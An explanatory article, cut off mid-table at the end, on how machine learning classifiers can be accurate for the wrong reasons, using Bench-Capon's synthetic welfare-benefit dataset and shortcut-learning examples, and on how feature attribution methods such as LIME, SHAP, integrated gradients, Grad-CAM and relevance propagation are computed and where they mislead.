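# Explaining opaque classifiers and testing whether they learned the right reasons

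## What it means for a classifier to decide for the right reasons

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label photographs with the names of animals, or use facts about an applicant to classify them as "eligible" or "not eligible". Developers collect examples labelled with the correct class, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels on most of the examples. The trained model gives an answer for every possible input, so it has a decision rule, but nobody wrote that rule by hand. In a neural network, the rule is spread across all the parameters, which number in the thousands in a small network and the billions in a large one, and nobody can follow a decision by reading them. Such a model is called opaque or, more commonly, a black box.

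An opaque classifier can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. This may not matter much in speech recognition, where people mainly want a correct transcript. In law or medicine, people expect a justification, and a bad reason that works on current cases may fail on new ones. Steging (2022), in *Responsible AI*, gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which some 26,000 parents faced wrongful accusations and an automated risk assessment system made wrong predictions for wrong reasons. Those errors eventually came to light, but there is much less cause to suspect a system whose predictions are nearly all correct.

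Researchers have two main ways to find out what a classifier has learned. They can compute an explanation of its decisions, or they can test it on cases that it will get right only if it has learned a particular reason.

### What accuracy leaves open

The standard check on a classifier is its accuracy on examples not used in training. Developers randomly split their labelled examples into a training set and a test set, train the classifier on the first, and count its correct answers on the second. Because the split is random, both sets follow the same distribution (abbreviated i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). A high score rules out that the model merely memorised its training examples, but it is weak evidence of which rule the model learned, because very different rules can agree on almost all data from the same distribution.

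In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule, and a test set with the same layout would not reveal which rule a network had learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

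Real classifiers fail in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe one that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting such problems in medical imaging, lists further cases, including the use of chest drains, a treatment for a collapsed lung, as a proxy for the condition itself.

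Better data collection would prevent some of this, though probably not all. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) mathematically analyzes a simplified model of very wide neural networks. Two such models that differ only in their random draw of features reach indistinguishable error on data like the training data, but very different errors on certain shifted data. When a model has more parameters than training examples, the examples do not determine a single solution, so the result depends partly on chance.

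Features like the metal token go by the name of shortcuts: they predict the label in the training data but are not a reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) turns this into a formal condition. Split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, and let $y$ be the correct answer. The spurious part is the one for which

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

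Under this definition, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but not once the model is in use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the label and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The standard example is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds by looking at the background. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so the background may still predict the label after deployment. It would then be spurious under the second definition but not the first.

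The task-based definition seems more useful here. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. Someone therefore has to specify what the task requires, because no statistic computed from the data can determine what counts as a shortcut.

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) uses "rationale" to mean the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule that a judge applies. A rationale consists of conditions and the way they combine. A classifier's learned rationale is sound if it matches the one the task requires. To check this, one needs a task whose required rationale is completely known.

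### Bench-Capon's welfare benefit

Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, built such a task. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, asked whether neural networks could handle legal concepts whose boundaries the law does not fix in advance. Critics objected that networks offer verdicts without explanations. Defenders replied that one could recover the rationale by examining the trained network. A real area of law would have been a poor place to try this, because where nobody fully understands the domain, nobody can mark the recovered rationale as right or wrong. So Bench-Capon invented a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions, given here with the symbols that Steging and colleagues later used:

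| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | Is of pensionable age: 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | $(Gender = female \land Age \ge 60) \lor (Gender = male \land Age \ge 65)$ |
| $C_2$ | Has paid at least four of the last five contributions | $Con_1 + Con_2 + Con_3 + Con_4 + Con_5 \ge 4$ |
| $C_3$ | Is the patient's spouse | $Spouse$ |
| $C_4$ | Is not absent from the UK | $\lnot Absent$ |
| $C_5$ | Has capital below £3,000 | $\lnot (Resources \ge 3000)$ |
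| $C_6$ | Lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, 50 miles or more away if an out-patient | $(Type = in \land Distance < 50) \lor (Type = out \land Distance \ge 50)$ |

$$Eligible \iff C_1 \land C_2 \land C_3 \land C_4 \land C_5 \land C_6$$

The conditions use 12 features: age, gender, the five contributions, spouse, absence, resources, patient type and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features with no bearing on the outcome, for a total of 64. The least laborious way to use a neural network is to feed it every fact on file, and the noise was there to show whether that does harm. (It did little.)

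*Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, a description of the data by Steging, Renooij, Bench-Capon and colleagues, ranks the conditions by how difficult they are expected to be to learn. Spouse and absence are the easiest because they are yes-or-no facts. The capital limit, which is a single threshold, and the contributions, which require counting, come next. The age condition is harder because its threshold depends on gender, and gender matters only for applicants aged 60 to 64. Distance is the hardest. Living close to the hospital counts in favour of one applicant and against another, depending on the type of patient, so neither distance nor patient type predicts anything by itself.

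A computer program generated the cases, 2,400 for each training set. Half of the applicants were eligible. Of the 1,200 others, the program made 200 fail each condition, and it did so in two versions, which Steging and colleagues call type A and type B:

- In type A data, the program filled in the remaining features of a refused applicant at random. Someone refused because of capital would therefore usually fail on other grounds too. The average refused applicant failed 4.1 of the six conditions.
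- In type B data, a refused applicant fails exactly one condition and satisfies the other five.

Researchers disagree about which type is closer to real life. Bench-Capon leaned towards type B because people with no hope of qualifying rarely apply, but he did not think the argument conclusive. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, call type A more realistic because nobody controls the distribution of real data as closely as type B requires. For an actual benefit, one could check by counting how many conditions each refused applicant failed. But that requires a list of the conditions, and the hope was that a neural network would make such a list unnecessary.

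### How four conditions are enough for 98.95%

Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of nodes between input and output) and measured these accuracies, in per cent:

| Hidden layers | Trained on A, tested on A | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A | Trained on B, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.25 | 72.25 | 99.25 | 97.91 |
| 2 | 98.90 | 76.67 | 99.00 | 98.08 |
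| 3 | 98.75 | 74.33 | did not converge | did not converge |

The networks trained on type A data classified 99% of cases correctly (first column) without learning all six conditions. When Bench-Capon varied only the features of one condition and kept the other five satisfied, the results showed that the networks had barely learned the age condition and had not learned the distance condition at all.

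The answer is simple arithmetic. Suppose a network applies $k$ of the conditions perfectly and treats the others as satisfied. It accepts every eligible applicant, so all its errors are among the 1,200 ineligible ones. It correctly refuses the $200k$ applicants whom the program made fail one of those $k$ conditions. The other $1200 - 200k$ have random values for the features of the $k$ conditions. If a random applicant fails any given condition half the time, each of the $k$ conditions halves the number who slip through, which leaves

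$$\text{missed}_A(k) = \frac{1200 - 200k}{2^k}.$$

With one condition the network misses 500 applicants, with two 200, with three 75, and with four only 25. Twenty-five errors in 2,400 cases is an accuracy of 98.95%. In type B data no refused applicant fails a second condition by accident, so the denominator disappears and the network misses all $1200 - 200k$. Side by side, in per cent and cut at two decimals as Bench-Capon cuts them:

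| Conditions learned | Accuracy on type A | Accuracy on type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.16 | 58.33 |
| 2 | 91.66 | 66.66 |
| 3 | 96.87 | 75.00 |
| 4 | 98.95 | 83.33 |
| 5 | 99.73 | 91.66 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |

On type A data, the last two conditions together account for about one percentage point, so learning them improves the classifier very little. They are also the two hardest to learn. On type B data, every condition accounts for more than eight points.

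The "half the time" figure is a cautious assumption. With the value ranges that Steging and colleagues used when they repeated the experiment, a random applicant passes the contributions condition only 6 times in 32 and the capital condition about 3 times in 10. The chance of passing both, plus the spouse and absence conditions, is about 1.4%. A network that had learned only these four conditions would misclassify five or six applicants in 2,400 and score about 99.8%. The networks Steging and colleagues trained on 50,000 type A cases also scored about 99.8% on type A data.

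A network that has learned four conditions perfectly should score 83.3% on type B data. Bench-Capon took the drop to between 72% and 77% as support for the four-condition account, but these scores are closer to what we would expect from a network that had learned three. Presumably the 1993 networks had learned even some of the easier conditions imprecisely. The networks that Steging and colleagues trained on 50,000 cases scored between 81% and 83.5%, much closer to the predicted 83.3%.

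In the 1993 results, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on type A cases whether it was trained on type A or type B data. But the two trained networks had learned different rationales. After the type B training, age and distance did affect the output in roughly the right way, though the cut-offs were still wrong. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

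These networks relied mostly on genuine reasons but left two out. They used no misleading feature such as a metal token, so a search for suspicious features would have found little wrong with them. Geirhos and colleagues would still call their decision rule a shortcut, because they apply the word to any rule that works on test data similar to the training data but fails on different data.

### Features, combinations and soundness

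Testing whether a network has learned the benefit's rationale means finding out which features its output depends on, how it combines them, and whether that combination is the one the benefit requires. A network can use the right features but combine them wrongly. Suppose a network adds points for living near the hospital and more points if the patient is an in-patient. Its output depends on both features of the distance condition, but under that condition living nearby should count in favor of an in-patient's spouse and against an out-patient's. An out-patient's spouse who lives 80 miles away qualifies, yet loses points for the distance. Someone who knew the network's exact formula would still need the text of the benefit to see that the formula is wrong.

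Real networks have this problem too. Steging and colleagues found one that, according to a standard explanation method, relied heavily on distance and patient type, although it did not combine them correctly. *Mask of Truth*, a study of classifiers for medical images, raises a similar worry about detecting glaucoma in photographs of the eye, where a model may focus on the correct region without using the correct feature in it.

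The literature on explanations uses the terms "plausible" and "faithful", and both differ from soundness. Suppose a network has learned only conditions 2 to 5 of the benefit, so that age, gender, distance and patient type have no effect on its output. One explainer (a procedure that takes a trained model and returns an account of its decisions) lists all 12 relevant features. This account is plausible because a benefits officer would find it convincing, but it is false because four of the features have no effect. Another explainer lists only the five contributions, spouse, absence and capital. This account is faithful because those are the features the network uses. The officer would rightly find it strange that age has no effect on decisions about a pensioners' benefit, but the fault is in the network, not the explanation. Soundness is a property of the network's rationale, which is unsound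 whichever account the officer reads.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

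That leaves indirect measures, which also have problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

### Choosing between an explanation and a test

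One eligible applicant in the data is a woman of 84 who has paid four of her five contributions, is the patient's spouse, is in the UK, has £1,569, and lives 74 miles from the hospital where her husband is an out-patient. A feature attribution gives each of the 64 features a number for how much it contributed to the network's decision about her. For an image, a saliency map shows such a number for each pixel as a heat map. A concept-based explanation uses human concepts such as stripes instead of single features. A person then compares the explanation with the reasons that ought to count. A major advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand what to look for, so an explanation can reveal a metal token that nobody had thought of. But the conclusion depends on how faithfully the explanation describes the network's decision and how well the reader can tell a sound rationale from a list of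 the right features.

A behavioural test looks only at outputs. To test the age condition, the tester builds a dedicated test set of applicants who satisfy conditions 2 to 6 but vary in age and gender, so that the correct answer depends on condition 1 alone. A network that ignores age will do badly on this set, however accurate it is elsewhere. The tester can also make a counterfactual edit to a single case, such as changing the woman's age from 84 to 50 and nothing else, and check whether the decision changes as it should. Because these tests don't use explanations, faithfulness isn't a concern. However, they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test.

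Anyone judging a classifier should therefore first establish whether the required rationale can be written down. The rule for the welfare benefit takes six lines, but a full rationale for recognising a cow probably can't be written down. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people mostly cannot formalise the intended solution to complex problems, which is why they turn to machine learning. Most practical cases fall between these two. A radiologist may be unable to state in full what pneumonia looks like on a scan, yet be certain that the hospital's metal token should make no difference, and it is possible to test whether it does. For such domains, Steging advises testing the parts of the rationale that are known. Where people can write down almost nothing, an explanation is the natural place to start, but there is a risk that they can judge it only by whether it looks right.

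The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Behavioural tests only require submitting inputs and reading the outputs. The same is true of some explainers, such as LIME, which makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple linear model to the responses. Many saliency maps need gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each pixel), and concept-based methods often need the activity of the network's inner layers. An outside auditor who can only file made-up applications and read the decisions could still run the age test on the welfare benefit, but could not look inside the network to find out why it failed.

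## Computing feature attributions and saliency maps

A feature attribution starts from one number that a classifier computes for a case, such as the probability that an applicant is eligible or an image's score for "cat", and divides it among the features of the case. Most methods divide it into a sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote the form that these methods share as

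$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i .$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ has its actual value and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is the output with every feature absent, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$. A positive $\phi_i$ counts in favour of the class and a negative one against it.

The difficulty is what "absent" should mean. A network with 64 inputs cannot process an application with the age left blank, so most methods put something else there (another applicant's age, a zero, a grey patch), and the attributions depend on what they put. Six widely used methods also differ in the access they need and in the question their numbers answer:

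| Method | Access | Question |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs on chosen inputs | Which features does a simple linear model need to imitate the classifier near this case? |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Outputs, plus background data | How much does the output change on average when this feature takes its actual value? |
| Input gradient | Gradients | How fast does the output change when this feature changes slightly? |
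| Integrated gradients | Gradients, plus a baseline input | How much of the difference from the baseline builds up through this feature? |
| Grad-CAM | Activity of an inner layer, and gradients | Which regions of the image raise the score of this class? |
| Relevance propagation | All weights and activity | How does the score divide when one passes it back through the network layer by layer? |

### LIME

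Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which has four steps:

1. Describe the case $x$ in components that people understand, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Each component is either present (1) or removed (0).
2. Generate $N$ variants by removing components at random, and record the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each variant $z$.
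3. Weight each variant by its nearness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Select at most $K$ components with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and choose their weights $w$ to minimise $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - w \cdot z')^2$, where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that describes the variant.

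The weights $w$ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". So the classifier had learned a shortcut, much like relying on the metal token in the X-rays.

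The width $\sigma$ strongly affects the weights, and there is no principled way to set it. (Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weighting as heuristic.) For example, if the variants of the case of an 84-year-old woman who qualifies for Bench-Capon's benefit differ in age only between 75 and 95, age gets a weight of about zero even for a classifier that applies the age condition perfectly, because all those ages are above the threshold of 60. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the general point that the sampled neighbourhood is not guaranteed to extend beyond a flat part of the classifier's output.

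The variants are random, so two runs on the same case can give different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Using more variants reduces it but takes longer. With $N = 5000$, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but around ten minutes to explain a large network's prediction for one image.

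Taking more samples doesn't fix two other problems. First, the components may be unable to express the classifier's reason. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of image patches can account for it, because the tint is everywhere. Second, if the classifier is far from linear even close to the case, no linear model describes it well there. The second problem can at least be measured, by checking how closely the linear model reproduces the classifier's outputs on the variants.

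### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the joint winnings of a group of players. To apply it to a classifier, treat the features as players. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that have their actual values, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's average output when values from background data fill in the rest. The attribution to feature $i$ is the average of what it adds to each coalition of the others:

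$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ features. The fraction is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly those in $S$ arrive before $i$.

Suppose a classifier applies the benefit's rule perfectly and outputs 1 for "eligible" and 0 otherwise. Compare an eligible woman of 62 with an otherwise identical man of 50. Changing only his gender or only his age wouldn't make him eligible, because neither a woman of 50 nor a man of 62 qualifies. Whichever feature changes second adds the full 1, so age and gender get ½ each. If the same man is compared with the woman of 84, age gets 1 and gender gets 0, because a man of 84 would qualify too. The attributions differ even though the rule is the same, because they describe the rule's effect on one applicant relative to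 another.

Lundberg and Lee favored these values, arguing that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition. They named the values SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

The 64 features of the welfare data form $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, coalitions. At a million coalitions per second, the exact calculation for one applicant would take about 585,000 years, even if each coalition needed only a single run of the classifier. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. A shortcut gives exact values for decision trees in reasonable time, but neural networks require sampling.

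The simplest way is to draw random arrival orders and average what each feature adds. The variance of this estimate falls in proportion to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead fits a linear model to sampled coalitions, as LIME does, but gives a coalition of $s$ features the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)} .$$

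When fitted with these weights on all the coalitions, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weights strongly favour very small and very large coalitions. For 64 features, the 64 coalitions of a single feature have about 16 times as much total weight as the $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ coalitions of 32 features. With a limited sample of coalitions, a feature that has no effect can still get a small non-zero coefficient, so small values among the 52 noise features of the welfare data would be weak evidence that a network uses them.

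A more consequential choice is how to fill in the absent features. Suppose a pneumonia classifier outputs 1 if the X-ray shows the metal token and 0 if not. Half of the X-rays show the token, and exactly those also have a printed label in the corner, which the classifier does not use. Consider an X-ray with both:

- If one fills in the absent features independently of the present ones, the label never changes the output. The token gets 0.5 and the label gets 0.
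- If one fills them in conditionally, using only values that occur together with the present ones, then the label alone implies the token and raises the average output from 0.5 to 1. The token and the label get 0.25 each.

Conditional SHAP values can give half the credit to a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but suggested assuming that features are independent as an approximation, and Kernel SHAP fills in features independently by default. When features are correlated, the conditional and independent versions measure different things.

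Researchers disagree about which is better. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the independent version for nearly all purposes because the conditional one conflates association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional one for risk management because the independent version runs the model on combinations that never occur, where its outputs may be meaningless. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) treats an attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it, so the calculation may not use artificial cases from outside that distribution.

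That definition seems reasonable for its intended purpose, understanding a model on the data it will receive in operation, but it seems like a bad restriction for finding shortcuts. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on stars and moons, only pictures that never occurred in training could separate shape from location. An X-ray with the token but without the label is the same kind of case.

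### Gradients and integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the observation that a linear classifier is easy to explain: the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score $S_c$ for class $c$:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

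The vector $w$ is the gradient, which can be computed with one backward pass through the network. A colour image has three values per pixel, so $w$ has three entries for each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of these entries as the pixel's brightness in a saliency map.

A bright pixel in this map means a small change there would change the score a lot. It doesn't show the direction of the change, because the absolute value drops the sign. It also doesn't mean the pixel contributed much to the present score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A network that has learned the age condition well is also flat at 84, so her age would look irrelevant from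 the gradient.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to fix this, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. If the computed sum doesn't match this difference, users need more steps in the numerical calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of it.

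The method can reveal shortcuts that a network has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies questions by type of answer. Most of the words it highlighted made sense, such as "how many" for a numeric answer, but it also highlighted "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer.

Attributions depend heavily on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey show with the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. In the benefit example, let $x_1 = 1$ mean that the applicant is the patient's spouse and $x_2 = 1$ that she is in the UK, and suppose both hold. Against a baseline of $(0,0)$, someone who meets neither condition, each feature gets ½. Against a baseline of $(1,0)$, a spouse who is abroad, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions are correct because each explains the difference from its own baseline.

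For images, the usual baseline is all black. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets no attribution however much the classifier relies on it. This is a serious drawback for X-rays, where a dark area can be the important feature. Other baselines, such as a blurred copy of the image or an average over many training images, avoid this problem but change what the image is compared with.

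Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. On the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values are computed by changing one feature at a time. Changing either feature alone leaves $f$ at 0, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective". Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients have also needed repair. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, then offers new uniqueness claims.

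### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Maps of single pixels tend to be hard to read. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave up fine detail to get maps that clearly distinguish one class from another. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose inner layers consist of feature maps: grids that record how strongly some learned pattern is present at each position. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map in the last such layer, with $Z$ positions, and let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$. The method first averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

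$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers only the matching animal. Some earlier gradient-based methods produced nearly the same map for both classes.

The maps have low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer has 14 by 14 positions, so each position covers a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 pixel image. A map may show that the network relies on the cat's body without showing whether it relies on the stripes. Maps from earlier layers have a finer grid but separate the classes less well. Setting negative totals to zero also removes all evidence against the class. If a metal token lowers the score for "healthy", it won't appear in the map for "healthy", so one also has to look at the map for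 "pneumonia".

Layer-wise relevance propagation makes no use of gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output, where relevance equals the classifier's score, and pass it backwards so that every layer has the same total. In the basic rule, each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

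$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to $j$, and $z_j$ the sum of the contributions to $j$, including any constant term. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, and the procedure ends at the pixels. When $z_j$ is close to zero the fraction explodes, so one common variant adds a small constant to the denominator, and some relevance leaks away.

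Another variant treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes it with two parameters, $\alpha$ for the positive part and $\beta$ for the negative part, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 received contributions of $+3$ and $-1$:

| Rule | Relevance of first input | Relevance of second input |
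|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 |
| $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$ | 2 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ | 4 | −2 |

All three rows add up to 2, as they should. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this freedom, defining the method by constraints that several procedures satisfy. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ worked well on one image network, while $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$ was more stable on a deeper one. But with $\beta = 0$, evidence against the class disappears from the heat map, so anyone who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether there was any.

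Relevance propagation can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function but are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input. At the input $(3, 1)$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while relevance propagation gives different attributions for each. This is a defect for someone who wants to know which decision rule a classifier follows, because both networks follow the same rule.

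### Which output, compared with what

The number that one divides is itself a choice. Most classifiers compute a raw score $s_k$ for each class, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities by $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. The gradients of the logit, the logarithm of the probability and the probability are related by

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\, \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} .$$

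Suppose a brighter photograph raises the logits of all classes equally. Brightness then has a positive gradient for the "cat" logit but a zero gradient for the "cat" probability. The logit's gradient shows what makes the image score high as a cat, while the probability's gradient shows what makes the classifier favor "cat" over the other classes. People who ask about a decision such as "eligible" usually want the second explanation.

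Plain gradients of the probability and its logarithm rank the features identically, since they differ only by the factor $p_c$, which is the same for every feature. In integrated gradients $p_c$ varies along the path, so the rankings can differ. Nguyen (2026) measured this difference in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, using 120 questions put to a language model. For the same output word, Nguyen computed integrated gradients of the logit, the probability and the log-probability, and compared how they ranked the words in the prompt. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the probability and the log-probability. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so the effect may well be smaller for a classifier with two classes, although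 the same formulas apply.

Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a "contract" that specifies five things: the score, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generates the output, and the features that can receive credit. Nguyen treats the classifier as the simple case, in which a single input leads to a single output and the input features receive all the credit, but the score and the comparison must still be chosen. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that fit classifiers better: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, the distribution of the perturbed cases, and the quantity that stays constant from layer to layer. Each method involves at least one of these choices, though none involves all five, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions.

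A usable statement for the 84-year-old woman might be: "Shapley values for the probability of 'eligible', with absent features filled in independently from 100 randomly chosen training applicants, estimated from 5,000 coalitions." Without it, two people who get different attributions for her can't tell whether they disagree about the classifier or made different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

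### Three classifiers with the same bar chart

Even when everyone agrees on the method, the output and the background, the attributions can still fail to show which rule the classifier follows. The benefit's distance condition is an example. Let $x_1 = 1$ if the applicant lives within 50 miles of the hospital and $x_2 = 1$ if the spouse is an out-patient. Applicants pass if exactly one of the two is true (an exclusive-or), meaning that they live near and the spouse is an in-patient, or they live far away and the spouse is an out-patient. For simplicity, assume the classifier has no other features and the four combinations are equally common in the background data.

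Take an applicant who lives near and whose spouse is an in-patient, so the input is $(1,0)$ and the correct output is 1. Two features have four coalitions:

- With both features absent, the average output over the background is $v(\varnothing) = \tfrac12$.
- With only $x_1 = 1$ in place, the output is 1 for an in-patient and 0 for an out-patient, so $v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12$.
- With only $x_2 = 0$ in place, the output is 1 for someone near and 0 for someone far, so $v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12$.
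- With both in place, $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$.

Each feature arrives first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr] = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.25$$

and $\phi_2 = 0.25$ by the same calculation. As a check, $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1$.

A classifier that has learned the opposite rule passes exactly the applicants who should fail. The first three averages are still ½, but $v(\{1,2\})$ is now 0, so each feature gets an attribution of −0.25.

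A third classifier adds points: it starts at ½, adds ¼ for living near and subtracts ¼ for living far, and likewise adds ¼ for an in-patient and subtracts ¼ for an out-patient. Its output is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)$. Because this rule is a plain sum, the points are the Shapley values. The table gives each classifier's output, with the attributions to distance and patient type in brackets:

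| Applicant | Correct rule | Inverted rule | Adding points |
|---|---|---|---|
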